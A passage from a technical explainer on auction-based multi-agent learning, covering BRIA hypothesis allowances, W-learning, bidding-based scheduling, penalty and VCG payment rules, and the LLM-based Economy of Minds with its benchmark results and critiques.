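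Oesterheld and colleagues therefore set two conditions on the allowances. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, so that no hypothesis is permanently shut out. But the total handed out, divided by the number of rounds, must go to zero. Paying 1/*n* in round *n* meets both conditions. A constant 0.05 per round would meet only the first, and overestimates could average 0.05 forever. Paying 1/*n*² would meet only the second, because the payments would add up to less than 1.65, and a hypothesis that lost that much could never return.

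In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest using allowances in a Hayek-style market too, by adding agents one at a time from an endless list and giving each some money. They don't prove that this is safe when winning bids go to the previous owner. The BRIA's limit on overestimates isn't enough to show that it is, because money that one agent wastes can then keep another solvent.

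### What the theorems guarantee

If some option is certain to pay at least a known amount in each round, a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. The proof uses a hypothesis that always recommends that option and promises exactly the guaranteed amount. The option always pays at least that much, so the BRIA can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the BRIA's estimates are at least as high as the guaranteed amounts, and its average reward must, in the long run, be at least its average estimate.

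A similar theorem covers options with random payoffs, which the BRIA learns to value at no less than their average. It also covers fixed payoffs that the BRIA lacks the computing power to predict, such as those set by digits of π.

These guarantees hold even if the other hypotheses don't bid sensibly, but the BRIA's set of hypotheses must include one that can identify the good option and its value. Oesterheld and colleagues usually take the set to be all programs that run within some time limit. If recognising the best option takes longer than that, the guarantees don't cover it.

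Running the auction takes only slightly more time than running the hypotheses, because the BRIA can start with a few hypotheses and add others slowly. But it must be slower than the hypotheses. Otherwise, one of them could compute the BRIA's choice in advance, promise a reward of 1 and recommend something else. The BRIA would keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever testing it.

The theorems also hold when the environment predicts the learner's choices and reacts to them. In such cases, the usual aim of low regret can be misleading. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a learner that always picks the first option earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second option would have paid 1. A learner that always picks the second option earns 0.25 and has no regret, because the first option would also have paid 0.25. Minimising regret therefore means earning less. A BRIA learns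 to pick the first option because it judges hypotheses only by rewards it has received.

When two BRIAs play a game against each other, each receives in the long run at least what it could guarantee by always making the same choice, whatever its opponent does. Beyond that, many outcomes are possible. Oesterheld and colleagues construct BRIAs that learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting regardless of the other's choice, but these BRIAs use a joint plan designed for the purpose. Oesterheld said in the interview with Filan that the learners in his own experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, generally defected.

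### How long it takes

All these results concern the limit and set no deadline. Oesterheld told Filan that the speed depends on how soon the right hypothesis receives enough money and on how much the learner spends on testing others. Some arithmetic shows how sharply these two aims can conflict. Suppose that an established hypothesis bids 0.5 and a better one, tenth on the list, has to save more than 0.5 from its allowances to outbid it:

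| Allowance for hypothesis *i* in round *n* | Rounds until the tenth can outbid 0.5 | Total handed out in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(*n* × *i*²) | About 3 × 10²¹ | About 24 |
| 1/(√*n* × *i*²) | About 660 | About 3,300 |

The first row is the example from Oesterheld and colleagues' proof. Both rules meet the conditions they set, but only the second would find the tenth hypothesis in practice. However, it also allows over a hundred times as much overestimation in the first million rounds. A list of all short programs would have far more than ten entries.

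The tests themselves can also be harmful. The BRIA follows any hypothesis again from time to time, however bad, if its promised reward keeps exceeding the BRIA's estimate. This is tolerable when a bad choice loses one round's reward, but it would be unacceptable if one bad choice could do permanent damage. The theory leaves out that possibility by judging each round separately.

### Chains of dependent decisions

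The simplest way to apply a BRIA to a longer task is to treat a whole episode as one decision. Each hypothesis then recommends a complete policy and promises its return, and the theorems apply to episodes instead of rounds. But a single hypothesis has to get the whole policy right, whereas the Hayek machine could build long solutions from agents that each handled only a part.

Oesterheld suggested to Filan that hypotheses could instead bid at every step for the discounted return from that point on, with the winner receiving its reward gradually. He thought this would probably work but had not analysed it in detail. Later tests can complicate this by ruining a good plan. If a plan needs 50 more steps and a bad hypothesis has a 1 per cent chance of taking over at each step, the plan has only about a 61 per cent chance of being completed. A hypothesis that recommends the plan has to lower its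 bid accordingly.

Selling an entire plan to one bidder would protect it from interruption, but *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a forum post, describes how resale can let a worse action win. Suppose an action leads to a coin flip that sets the reward at 15 or 5, so a bidder should pay up to 10 for it. Suppose also that the owner must sell to anyone who offers more than it paid. A second bidder can wait for the flip and buy the plan for just over 10 if the reward will be 15. The first owner then gets about 10 or 5, an average of 7.5, so it will bid no more than that, and an action worth only 8 can win.

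If several informed bidders competed after the flip, they could push the price up to 15 and restore the first owner's average to 10, but the result would again depend on accurate resale prices. According to the post, if owners could refuse to sell, a bidder that started rich could buy long plans cheaply and use the income to keep others out.

Qi and colleagues prove a guarantee for tasks with many steps, assuming that every bid is close to the true value. If no bid is off by more than β, the winner's action is worth at most 2β less than the best one. These losses can add up over the steps, so with β at 0.02, 20 steps and no discounting, the system could lose up to 0.8.

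## What happens when the bidders pursue different objectives?

In the auction economies described so far, all agents draw on one stream of reward, and an agent that loses an auction earns nothing from that step. An engineer building a robot to clean a house, recharge its battery and put out fires can instead give each task its own agent with its own reward, and let the agents bid for control. Losing can then leave an agent worse off, because the winner may move the robot away from where the loser needs to go. An agent's bid should therefore reflect its *stake*, the difference between the reward it can expect if it acts and the reward it can expect if another agent does.

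### Bidding the expected loss

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, introduced a scheme in which Q-learning agents with separate goals compete for control of one robot. A small example in Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, explains why they bid their stakes:

| Action | Worth to agent 1 | Worth to agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
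| Second | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

If each agent bids the Q-value of its favourite action, agent 1 wins with 1.1 against 0.9, and agent 2 gets nothing. But agent 1 would lose only 0.1 by letting agent 2 choose the action, while agent 2 loses 0.9 when agent 1 chooses. If they bid these losses instead, agent 2 wins and their combined value rises from 1.1 to 1.9.

W-learning estimates the loss from experience. Whenever agent *i* loses in state *x*, it moves its bid *W_i(x)* some of the way towards

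$$Q_i(x,a_i) - \left(r_i + \gamma \max_b Q_i(y,b)\right),$$

where *a_i* is the action it wanted, and *r_i* and *y* are the reward and the new state that the winner's action gave it. Suppose the cleaning agent expects 0.8 from its own action. The fire agent wins and moves the robot to a place where the cleaning agent earns nothing and has prospects of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.6, these are worth 0.3, so the cleaning agent's bid moves towards 0.5. The winner leaves its own bid alone. Its expected loss is zero, so updating would lower its bid until it lost the lead, and the competition would never settle.

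No money changes hands in W-learning. A fixed rule computes each bid, so an agent can't exaggerate. But the rule calculates bids as if the loser will regain control at the next step, so it understates the harm of losing many auctions in a row.

Humphrys tested several such schemes on a simulated house robot that fights fires, picks up dirt, follows strangers and keeps out of the family's way:

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
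|---|---|
| One Q-learner for all goals | 6.3 |
| Hand-written program with strict priorities | 8.6 |
| W-learning, with bids based on part of the state | 13.4 |
| Separate agents and a switch that learns which to obey | 13.6 |
| W-learning, with bids based on the full state | 14.9 |
| Agents that bid their Q-values | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

In the negotiated version, agents look up their losses instead of learning them. A randomly chosen agent proposes an action, and every other agent works out its loss, which is how far the Q-value of that action falls below the Q-value of its own favourite. The agent with the largest loss becomes the proposer if its loss exceeds the one that put the current proposer in place. This took 2.3 rounds on average with eight agents, but it works only if every agent can evaluate the others' actions.

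The comparison with a single Q-learner favours the bidding schemes in two ways. An agent that earns 1 for success outbids an otherwise identical agent that earns 0.1, so someone has to decide how much each goal counts. Humphrys used a genetic algorithm to search for the reward sizes that gave the robot the highest overall score, so that score shaped the agents' bids even though they didn't see it. The Q-learner also had to approximate a table of more than ten million entries with neural networks, whereas most of the small agents could store their values exactly.

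*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic, 2024) used Deep W-learning, a neural-network version of W-learning, to choose among 42 configurations of a web server. One agent tried to reduce response time, and the other tried to reduce cost. The pair achieved slightly faster responses than a single learner that added the two objectives together, but at a slightly higher cost. The differences were small relative to the variation in the results.

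### A budget that covers both objectives

An agent that chooses its own bids would always bid as much as it could if bidding were free. In *Auction-Based Scheduling*, Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan (2023) give two agents limited budgets that add up to 1. At each step, the higher bidder chooses the next move and pays its bid to the other agent, who then has more to bid in the next auction. Each agent's objective is a condition that a path through a graph either meets or fails, such as reaching one of several targets.

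In one of their examples, the path goes from the start to one of two places, and from there to a target:

| Place | Exits | Budget Blue needs | Budget Red needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left, Right | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Left | A target for Blue only, a target for both | 0 | 1/2 |
| Right | A target for Red only, a target for Blue only | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last two columns give each agent's *threshold*, the budget above which it can reach one of its own targets however the other agent bids and moves. The threshold is 0 at one of the agent's targets and 1 at a dead end. Everywhere else it is the average of the lowest and highest thresholds among the exits, and the agent should bid half the difference between those two.

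Suppose Blue has 0.35 and Red has 0.65. At the start, Blue bids 0.25 to go left. Red needs 0.50 on either side, so it bids 0. Blue wins and pays Red 0.25, which leaves Red with 0.90. On the left, either exit meets Blue's objective, so Blue bids 0, while Red bids 0.50 and moves to the shared target. If Red had bid 0.30 at the start to force the path to the right, Blue would have received that money. Blue would then have had 0.65 against Red's 0.35, enough to win the next auction and reach its own target there.

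Fixed turns would not work as well. If Red chose the first move and Blue the second, Blue could respond to either choice by moving to one of its own targets that is useless to Red.

Avni and colleagues prove that there are budgets that guarantee both objectives, whatever either agent's opponent does, if and only if the two thresholds at the start add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 3/4. In a test on four versions of a grid, Blue's threshold was always 0.125, while Red's was 0.75, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875. The method succeeded on the first three versions and failed on the last, where the sum was exactly 1. Only Red's target moved between versions, so Blue's agent could stay the same.

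The condition can fail even when a path satisfies both agents. If the left-hand target, which suits only Blue, were instead a dead end for both agents, each would need 1/2 at the start, because a hostile opponent could move to the dead end. Avni and colleagues therefore also consider agents that assume the other won't ruin its own chances, which lowers both thresholds to 1/4. They prove that, under this assumption, suitable budgets always exist for two agents that each want to reach a target, provided that some target suits both and no place has more than two exits.

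### More than two budgets

*Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to share control by choosing the next agent to act at random instead of holding an auction. Strict alternation can fail even on a simple task. If one agent always heads left and the other always heads right, the robot steps back and forth forever. Random choice will eventually favour one agent for long enough to reach its target, and later the other. If the agents follow certain rules agreed in advance, the approach handles any number of objectives, including many pairs for which no budgets work. But it doesn't guarantee that a target will be reached by any deadline, and the random choice ignores how urgently each agent needs to act.

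Auction-based scheduling was limited to two agents until July 2026, when *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) extended the underlying theory. In this version, agents bid whole coins and the winner divides its payment evenly among the others.

With three agents, what an agent can guarantee depends on how the other agents' coins are divided, as well as on its own budget. Suppose that agent 1 holds 3 of 11 coins and has to win one of two auctions, while agents 2 and 3 work together to stop it. If agents 2 and 3 hold 4 coins each, agent 2 wins the first auction with a bid of 4, which leaves the three with 5, 0 and 6. Agent 3 then wins the second with a bid of 6. If agent 2 holds all 8 coins instead, it can win the first auction with 4, but the budgets become 5, 4 and 2, and agent 1 wins the second with 5. Budget thresholds from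 the two-agent case therefore can't simply carry over.

Avni and Murra show that the method can still work. In an example with three objectives and one coin per agent, each agent can guarantee its own objective against the other two combined, so together they achieve all three. But even with budgets fixed in advance, deciding whether a group of agents can guarantee an objective is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Avni and Murra leave finding starting budgets that suit every agent to future work.

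### A penalty instead of a payment

Many objectives are a matter of degree, and some appear only while a system is running. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) uses the example of a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. In the paper's Cat Feeder task, eight cats wander over a 30-by-30 grid. Each cat has its own agent, which earns 50 if the robot reaches the cat within 200 steps and loses 50 if it doesn't. Every five steps, each agent bids a whole number from 0 to 6, and the highest bidder steers the robot for the next five steps. Ties are broken at random.

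The agents have no budgets. Instead, a bid of *b* reduces an agent's reward by *ρb*, where *ρ* is 0.1 in this task. Nobody receives the penalty, so the design abandons conservation of money. Shabadi and Mallik compare a *winner-pays* rule, which penalizes only the winner, with an *all-pay* rule, which penalizes every bidder.

They measure urgency by an agent's *control gain*:

$$G_i = V_i^{\text{win}} - V_i^{\text{lose}}.$$

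The first term is the total reward the agent can expect if it controls the next five steps. The second is the total it can expect if the rival that suits it least controls them. Both terms include the results of later auctions, so they don't depend on W-learning's assumption that a loser regains control at once. If all the cats sit in one corner, every agent has a small control gain because any winner will take the robot there.

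Let *p* be an agent's chance of winning with a bid of *b*. Its expected payoff, compared with losing, is *p*(*G* − *ρb*) under winner-pays and *pG* − *ρb* under all-pay.

### When the most urgent agent wins

Shabadi and Mallik prove that under winner-pays, the agent with the largest control gain wins in any Nash equilibrium in which agents don't randomise, provided two conditions hold. The penalty for the highest allowed bid must be larger than any agent's control gain, and the largest control gain must exceed the next largest by more than *ρ*.

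For example, suppose *ρ* is 0.1 and two agents have control gains of 0.55 and 0.25. The second won't bid more than 2, because winning with a bid of 3 would bring a penalty of 0.30, which exceeds its gain. The first can bid 3, win and keep a net gain of 0.25. Winner-pays is a first-price auction, so the first agent has no reason to bid its full 0.55. The penalty discourages overbidding, but it doesn't make bids truthful in Vickrey's sense.

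The proof overlooks ties, and the theorem can fail because of them. Suppose the control gains are 0.45 and 0.30, which satisfies both conditions, and both agents bid 3:

| Agent | Average payoff from the tie | Payoff from bidding 4 | Payoff from bidding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control gain 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Control gain 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

Neither agent can do better by changing its bid, so this is an equilibrium, and the less urgent agent takes control half the time. If the more urgent agent leads by more than 2*ρ*, this cannot happen, because outbidding its rival is always worth the extra penalty.

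The all-pay theorem requires at least three agents and a strict order among the three largest control gains. No equilibrium exists without randomising, because a loser would rather bid 0, and the winner would then rather bid less. In the only equilibrium, the two most urgent agents randomise and the rest bid 0. The most urgent agent wins with probability

$$1 - \frac{G_{\text{second}}}{2\,G_{\text{first}}}.$$

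It wins 75 per cent of the time if its control gain is twice the runner-up's, and just over half the time if the two gains are almost equal.

Neither theorem covers the most urgent moments in Cat Feeder. The highest bid of 6 carries a penalty of only 0.6, but an agent whose cat is about to disappear can gain up to 100 by winning, the difference between earning 50 and losing 50. Two such agents can both bid 6, and the winner is then random.

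### Cats and spaceships

Shabadi and Mallik trained the agents with PPO, each on its own reward minus its penalties. The agents in Cat Feeder share one network, which receives a description of the particular cat each agent serves. In Cat Feeder, the score is the number of requests fulfilled minus the number that expired. In Assault and Air Raid, two Atari games, it is the game's own score. The table gives averages over ten runs:

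| Method | Cat Feeder | Assault | Air Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay | 72.52 | 576.64 | 3,870 |
| Winner-pays | 49.44 | 556.05 | 3,903 |
| Best single policy | 51.78 | 358.60 | 3,549 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.27 | 310.80 | 2,438 |

The comparison with a single policy depends heavily on how that policy is trained. Three simpler versions scored between −52 and −14 on Cat Feeder. The version in the table, which gave more weight to cats with less time left, did about as well as winner-pays, but all-pay still scored clearly higher than both.

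That is surprising, because the theory gives all-pay the weaker guarantee. A possible reason is that under all-pay a losing agent pays for a bid that is too high and learns to lower it, whereas under winner-pays a losing bid costs nothing.

Other tests on Cat Feeder suggest that the size of the bidding penalty matters. With no penalty, all the agents overbid and performance dropped, and with a very large penalty they stopped competing. Information about the other cats mattered less. Removing it raised the winner-pays score to 55.80 and lowered the all-pay score only to 67.55.

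In both Atari games the player shoots at alien ships, and each ship had its own agent. In Assault the agents usually bid 0, so random tie-breaking chose the winner most of the time. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that the improvement in Assault may come from splitting the task into separate objectives rather than from learned bids. In Air Raid the single policy's results varied so much between runs that the gap between it and the bidding agents means little.

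New objectives are easy to add when the agents are copies of one another. After training with eight cats, the system handled up to 14 without retraining. The robot had no extra time, so the average number of meals per episode for the least-served cat fell from 8.2 with eight cats to 4.1 with 14.

Combining different kinds of objectives took more work. When Shabadi and Mallik added a battery and a charging agent, they barred that agent from bidding until the battery ran low, then added 2 to its bids once the battery was at half charge or less. The system almost never ran out of power, partly because of these hand-written priorities.

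### One large stake against several small ones

Giving control to the most urgent agent doesn't always produce the most total reward. Suppose one action gives agent A a reward of 5 and agents B and C nothing, while another gives B and C 3 each and A nothing. A gets control because it has the most to gain, but the second action would produce a total of 6.

| Action | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
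| First | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A's stake is 5, while B and C have stakes of 3 each. A wins, and the system earns 5 when it could have earned 6. When *ρ* is small, the winner-pays theorem guarantees this result. B and C could beat A by pooling their bids, but each would rather let the other pay.

Shabadi and Mallik describe the same weakness in Cat Feeder. The robot may cross the grid for one cat that is about to leave, even when several cats with slightly more time are waiting in the opposite corner. They suggest adding something like majority voting. A simple vote would make the opposite mistake if B and C gained only 1 each, because they would still outvote A, which gains 5.

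Humphrys warned that methods that serve the majority may abandon an agent facing a loss it can never recover from. That is a fault if the designer wants to protect each objective rather than maximise the sum of the rewards.

### Charging for harm to others

If the aim is the highest total, the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment* offers a way to get it from self-interested bidders. Each agent reports what every available action is worth to it, and the auction picks the action with the highest total. Each agent then pays for the harm it does to the others, which is the best total they could have had without it minus the total they get from the chosen action:

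$$\text{payment}_i = \max_a \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*).$$

Here *v_j(a)* is the value that agent *j* reports for action *a*, and *a** is the chosen action. In the example, the auction picks the second action:

| Agent | Others' best total without it | Others' total from the chosen action | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
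| C | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Without B, the first action would win with 5 against 3, so B pays the 2 that the others lose. C pays 2 for the same reason. When a single item is for sale and losers don't care who gets it, this rule is the second-price auction.

Honest reporting is a dominant strategy. An agent's payoff is its own value for the chosen action plus the others' reported total, minus an amount it can't affect. An honest report makes the auction choose the action that maximises that sum, so the agent can't do better by lying. If B understated its value as 1, the first action would win and B would lose its profit of 1. If the second action were worth only 2 each to B and C, but B claimed 4, the auction would choose the second action and B would pay 3 for something worth 2.

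With eight cats and eight possible controllers, the rule requires 64 values instead of eight bids, and every agent has to predict where each rival would take the robot. The values also need a common scale, as they did in Humphrys's experiments.

The payments can't simply go back to the agents either. If B and C received a share that depended on their own reports, they would have a new reason to misreport. An engineer can subtract the payments from the agents' training rewards, as Shabadi and Mallik do with their penalties. But in an economy where agents need wealth to survive, the same payments would take money from useful agents.

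The rule is also vulnerable to joint exaggeration. Suppose the second action is again worth 2 each to B and C, but both report 6. Either report alone beats A's 5, so neither B nor C changes the result and neither pays anything. The system earns 4 instead of 5. Neither agent can gain by correcting its report alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, much like the wrong-winner equilibria of the second-price auction. Learning agents could drift into it without agreement, because they pay nothing for exaggerating.

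As with the second-price auction, honesty stops being a dominant strategy once later auctions decide what an action is worth.

An engineer who controls all the agents could skip the payments, read their Q-values directly and choose the action with the highest sum. Humphrys described this method in 1996 but hadn't yet tested it. The method has its own flaw when each agent has learned its Q-values as if it would keep control from then on. Suppose two cats in opposite corners will leave at the same moment, and the robot has time to reach only one. Each agent's Q-values still assume the robot will reach that agent's cat, so the sum includes the rewards for both. It continues to include both for as long as the robot can hover between the cats and still reach either one. Humphrys expected methods that add up the agents' interests to cause this kind of dithering, in which the robot never follows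 a goal through.

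## Does the auction economy work when the agents are language models?

Baum's agents were short programs, and those of Chang and colleagues were small neural networks. In Economy of Minds, which Qi and colleagues introduced in June 2026, each agent consists of prompts for a large language model. All the agents share one model with fixed weights, so they differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. In the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, Qi says the aim was to find out whether limited agents can form a system "substantially more capable than any single member".

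### From prompt to payment

Each agent has two prompts. The model uses the first, a wake-up condition, to decide whether the agent should enter the auction in the current state, and follows the second if the agent wins. Among the agents that wake up, the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the previous winner under the bucket brigade, the Hayek machine's first-price rule. The last agent to act receives the reward for the outcome.

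Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3 and an answerer bids 4. They act in that order, and a correct answer earns 10:

| Agent | Pays | Profit if the answer is correct | Profit if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Executor | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Answerer | 4 | 6 | −4 |

Every so often the agents pay rent, and any agent that runs out of money leaves the population. The model creates new agents in two ways, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation and exploration. In exploitation, it writes a variation on the prompts of the richest agent. In exploration, it rewrites the prompts of a bankrupt or poor agent to correct what went wrong.

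The scheme resembles Hayek3 but changes several of its rules:

| Rule | Hayek3 | Economy of Minds |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | The agent's estimate for the state it would produce | A number fixed at the agent's first auction |
| Limit on the bid | The agent's wealth | None |
| A new agent's starting money | Its creator pays | New money |
| Regular charge | Tax on each instruction executed | The same rent for every agent |
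| After a bankruptcy | The seller keeps what it received | The program restores the survivors' earlier wealth and repeats the task |

The last rule partly offsets the new money. Suppose a newcomer starts with 20 and loses 3 on every purchase because it pays more than the state is worth. After six tasks it has 2 left, and the seventh purchase bankrupts it. The program cancels the seventh sale, but the sellers keep the 18 that the newcomer lost on the first six. No creator bears that loss, so an agent can live partly on money that came neither from the world nor from another agent's earnings. Rent and first payments take money out, but nothing ensures that they remove as much as newcomers bring in.

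### A newcomer always bids more

To guarantee each newcomer a trial, the auction sets its bid slightly above its rivals' and never changes that bid. The bid depends only on the rivals, so it contains no information about how good the newcomer is.

Suppose the answerer is right 60 per cent of the time. The chance to answer is worth 6 to it, and it bids 4. A new answerer, right only 45 per cent of the time, enters with a bid of 4.10. It makes 0.40 per win on average, so it survives and wins every auction in which both wake up. The better agent can't raise its bid, so it pays rent without earning anything until it goes bankrupt. Its method survives only if the model has written a variation on that agent's prompts.

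Further newcomers then push up the winning bid. Above 4.50 the weaker answerers lose money, and above 6 the better ones do too. The rising price eventually separates good agents from bad, and bankruptcy stops it from rising forever. But if each newcomer adds 0.10, the bid takes about 20 newcomers to climb from 4 to 6, and one of the experiments had only 30 training tasks.

Bids in Economy of Minds are fixed, so the ranking of any two agents is too. If the planner outbids the executor once, it does so in every state in which both wake up. In Hayek3 and the system of Chang and colleagues, the ranking could change from one state to the next. Economy of Minds has to rely mostly on the wake-up conditions to select different agents in different states.

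Qi and colleagues also tried having the language model write the bids, giving all agents the same constant bid, and making bids proportional to wealth. They report, without figures, that the newcomer rule worked best, and connect this with Baum's observation that adaptive bids can produce speculative bubbles.

### What the theory assumes

Qi and colleagues argue that selection makes bids approximate values even though no agent ever changes its bid. For a situation *x* that keeps recurring, let *V\*(x)* be the most that any available agent could expect to earn by winning there, including the resale price. Let *β(x)* be the highest bid among the agents that survive and keep winning there. Their theorem is

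$$V^*(x) - \varepsilon_{\max} \;\le\; \beta(x) \;\le\; V^*(x),$$

where *ε_max* is the largest amount by which a newcomer outbids its rivals. The upper limit holds because an agent that pays more than it earns on average goes bankrupt. The lower limit holds because, while the top bid is too low, a good newcomer can outbid everyone and still make a profit.

The proof assumes that average payoffs don't change and that new, nearly optimal agents keep appearing. The first assumption conflicts with the mechanism, because payoffs include the next winner's bid, which newcomers push up. It could hold at the last step, then at the step before it once bids at the last step have settled, and so on backwards. The second assumption requires the language model to eventually write a good prompt, which is much of what the experiments have to establish.

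The theorem also treats each situation separately, whereas an agent has one bid for all of them. An agent worth 8 in half of its situations and 2 in the other half can break even by bidding 5, which is 3 too low in the first half and 3 too high in the second. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this averaging.

Their guarantee for tasks with many steps limits the loss when every bid is close to its true value. They add that the average loss per episode shrinks to zero if the largest error does. But the selection theorem allows an error of up to *ε_max* that never shrinks, and it covers only the top bid. The two results together therefore don't prove that the system learns the best policy.

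Bankruptcy offers limited protection against collusion. A group's survival depends only on its dealings outside the group, as in Miller and Drexler's market. A group that earns 10 per task from the world and pays outsiders 8 can survive whatever its members charge one another. Qi and colleagues prove that colluding agents disappear only if every subgroup that could survive loses money in its dealings outside the subgroup. They also note that a profitable cartel could become a monopoly.

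### Results on five tasks

Qi and colleagues restricted what each agent could do, then compared the economy with systems of unrestricted agents. The main comparison is with ReAct, in which one agent with the same model alternates between reasoning and using tools. GEA also uses unrestricted agents, but they evolve and share experience.

| Task | Economy, mean | Economy, best or headline result | Comparisons |
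|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B (% correct) | 43.9 | 57.0 | Single agent 51.9 |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B (% correct) | Not given | 45.1 | Single agent 44.3 |
| Finance-Agent-Bench (% correct) | 52.5 | 65.0 | ReAct 45.0, GEA 50.0, debate between agents 50.0 |
| FrontierScience-Research (% correct) | 8.5 | 20.0 | GEA 1.8 mean, 5.0 best |
| Accelerator design (energy × delay, lower is better) | Not given | 39.3 | ReAct 43.1, DOSA 80.2 |
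| Cloudcast (cost, lower is better) | 673 | 657 | OpenEvolve 930, repeated sampling 999 |

MATH consists of competition problems at five levels of difficulty. The economy began with planners, executors and verifiers that could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time, and it trained on 100 problems. The headline result with Llama is the best run, which rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent, above the 51.9 per cent that the model's developers report for a single unrestricted agent. The mean was 43.9 per cent, 8 points below the single agent. The Gemma result leads by less than a point and is probably also a best run, since it appears in the same column.

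The same Llama model gets more than half of the problems right when it can write at length, so most of the improvement from the low starting score recovers ability that the token limit had taken away. Recovering so much through short contributions from separate agents is still an achievement. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 10 to 20 per cent. Training in the reverse order, from hard problems to easy ones, brought the overall score to only about 47 per cent.

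Finance-Agent-Bench consists of questions about company filings. Each agent had one of four tools, so none could do the research alone. In the main experiment, the score rose from 45 to 60 per cent, but the test set had only 20 questions, so correct answers rose from 9 to 12. GEA and the debating agents each answered 10 correctly. The standard error of a single score near 50 per cent on 20 questions is about 11 percentage points.

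The science test also had 20 questions, so the economy's best score of 20 per cent means four correct answers, against one for GEA. Qi and colleagues took the best score from several checkpoints during training, which favours a system whose scores fluctuate. The mean scores are a better comparison, and the economy also leads on those, with 8.5 per cent against 1.8 per cent for GEA.

For accelerator design, the agents searched for efficient ways to run 24 neural-network operations on a chip. The economy's average score was half that of DOSA, a specialised method that doesn't use a language model (lower is better). A single ReAct agent achieved about nine tenths of that improvement, so much more of it came from the language model than from the market. The economy repeatedly found a known design pattern that keeps partial sums in fast memory, although nobody had given it the pattern as a template.

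The economy's strongest result was on Cloudcast, where the agents edited a program that routes data between cloud providers. The starting program had a cost of about 1,035. The economy lowered this to an average of 673 over three attempts, compared with 930 for OpenEvolve, a system that evolves code with a single agent. The economy needed 30 episodes and OpenEvolve 300 iterations, but one episode can contain more than 20 turns, and every agent runs its wake-up check before each turn. Repeated sampling with several agents reached only 999, so having many agents isn't enough by itself. Some form of learning from one attempt to the next made the difference, though OpenEvolve also learns this way.

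### What the auction contributes

To find out which parts of the economy mattered, Qi and colleagues removed them one at a time on Finance-Agent-Bench:

| Version | Mean score (%) | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auctions | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No exploitation | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| No exploration | 26.0 | 40.0 |

Removing auctions lowers the mean by 4.5 points, less than one question out of 20. Removing exploitation lowers it by 19 points, and removing exploration lowers it by 26.5. How the system writes and replaces prompts therefore matters far more here than how it chooses the next agent.

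Both versions with only one source of new agents did worse on average than the untrained population, which scored 45 per cent. If every new agent is a variation on the richest one, the population may lose agents with a tool it needs. If every new agent is a repaired failure, the methods that worked don't spread.

The auction itself is harder to judge, because Qi and colleagues don't explain what replaced it. Their tests also don't separate the effect of the auction from that of the payments. They could have tested whether resale prices assign credit usefully by keeping the auctions but dividing each reward equally among the agents that had acted.

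A second set of tests on MATH varied the rent and the rewards. Multiplying the rent by 10 lowered the mean from 43.9 to 41.8. Cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9. Qi and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the balance between reward and rent. It is equally possible that the exact balance matters little, since all three versions stayed far above the initial 15.9.

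### How the prompts change

The science experiment shows most clearly what the population learned. Descendants of one executor took part in nine of the eleven successful training episodes. The original executor's prompt had four general instructions, such as showing intermediate algebra. The prompt of a fifth-generation descendant had eight, including comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the result back into the original equations. These instructions apply to many subjects, and agents with them later succeeded on questions about spectroscopy and protein purification.

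Qi and colleagues argue that better prompts also shortened the chains of agents. In episode 11, a physics question took ten turns, three of them by verifiers. In episode 33, a planner, an executor and an answerer solved the protein question by themselves, while the verifiers' wake-up conditions kept them out of the auction. By then, the executor's prompt covered much of the verifiers' work.

The trend is weak, however, because episode 8 had already taken the same three-turn route and episode 36 took ten turns again. The auction code didn't change between these episodes, and living agents kept their bids, so the wake-up conditions determined much of the order in which agents acted. Hand-written rules also shaped the order, such as one that let only answerers bid near the end of an episode.

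### One agent with every tool

A population of specialists could collapse if one agent were able to do everything. Qi and colleagues added an agent with all four tools to the finance economy. It gained some descendants around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks, but its line then shrank back to a single agent. The groups specialising in company filings and in web searches each grew to between five and eight agents.

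The paper's explanation is based on the evolved prompts. The generalist's prompt gained broad advice about complete time series, consistent accounting and cross-checking sources. The filings agent's prompt became more exact about a few common errors, such as using the wrong fiscal year or mistaking one segment's figure for the company total.

Other explanations are possible. A frozen bid puts any older agent, however capable, at a disadvantage against newcomers, and the test appears to cover a single run. The test also counts agents instead of correct answers, so it shows that specialists survived but not that the system performed better with them.

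### When language models name their own prices

A language model could in principle read the auction rules and choose each bid. Qi and colleagues had little success with this, and two studies from 2026 suggest why.

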